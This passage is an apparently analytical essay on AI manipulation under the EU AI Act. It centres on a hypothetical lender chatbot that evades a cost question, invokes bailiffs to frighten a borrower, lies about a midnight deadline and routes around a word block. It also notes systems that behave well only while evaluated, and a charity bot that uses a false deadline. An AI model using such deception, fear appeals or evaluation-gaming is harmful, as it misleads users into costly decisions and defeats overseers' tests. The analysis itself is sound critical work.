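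In its guidelines, the European Commission suggests judging a system by its likely effect on an average member of the group it targets, but allows regulators to consider particular individuals where the influence is personalised. This matters because a message that doesn't affect 99 people may panic the hundredth, and an average can hide that harm. The guidelines also mention systems that learn to recognise when they are being evaluated and behave well until the evaluation ends. For such a system, a reassuring test of its tendency to manipulate may be very weak evidence of what customers will experience.

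### A lender's chatbot

Suppose a lender trains a chatbot to get as many people as possible to sign loan contracts. Owen owes £6,000 on his credit cards. At £240 a month, he will pay off the debt in 30 months, for a total of £7,200. The chatbot offers to replace the debt with a six-year loan at £150 a month, which would cost him £10,800.

The system correctly tells Owen that he would pay £90 less each month. When he asks for the loan's total cost, it replies that most customers care more about breathing space. Owen has mentioned a daughter, so it asks how she would feel if bailiffs came to the door, although he has never missed a payment. The lender makes the same offer every day, but the system tells Owen that it ends at midnight, and he signs at 11:40 pm.

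A neutral description can begin with what each message does. The first gives Owen a reason to take the loan, the second draws his attention away from a fact he asked for, the third makes him afraid of something unlikely in his circumstances, and the fourth is false. The lender's records could show what the messages are for. Suppose the chatbot mentions bailiffs to 60 per cent of customers with children and 4 per cent of the rest, whatever their payment history. When engineers make it state the total cost, the share of customers who sign falls from 18 per cent to 7. When they block the word "bailiffs" and train it further, it starts to mention court letters instead.

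This is good evidence that the chatbot selects whatever gets signatures, and that fear is one of its methods. Someone who saw nothing wrong with the lender's business could accept that description. The description is enough to count as manipulation on Klenk's definition, and also on Noggle's later one, since the chatbot works by getting Owen to make mistakes. Baron's formula requires a person, such as a manager who reads the engineers' results and has them remove the total cost again because she wants the signatures back. She has the aim and has noticed the risk.

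We need further reasons to judge the lender's conduct wrong. Lying about the deadline is wrong whether or not it is manipulation. As for the bailiffs, none of the usual excuses seems to apply. Owen didn't agree to let anyone play on his fears, and he hadn't joined a contest in which people expect it. He was open to reason, since he asked the right question. The loan wasn't for his own good, because it cost him an extra £3,600. The lender wronged him, and the manager is to blame for it.

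Under the AI Act, the techniques and their effect seem clear enough, and the argument would be about whether £3,600 is significant harm to someone in Owen's position. If the lender had targeted people with the chatbot because they were poor, a regulator could use Article 5(1)(b), which bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely.

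Suppose a debt charity uses the same false deadline. Owen has stopped opening his post and has a court hearing on Thursday. To get him to ring, the charity's chatbot tells him that its advisers are free only until midnight. He rings, and the advisers save him a good deal of money. As before, the chatbot got him to act by giving him a false belief about how long he had. The AI Act would probably not apply, because no significant harm was likely. But the charity should have told Owen about his real deadline, Thursday's hearing, if that would have made him ring.
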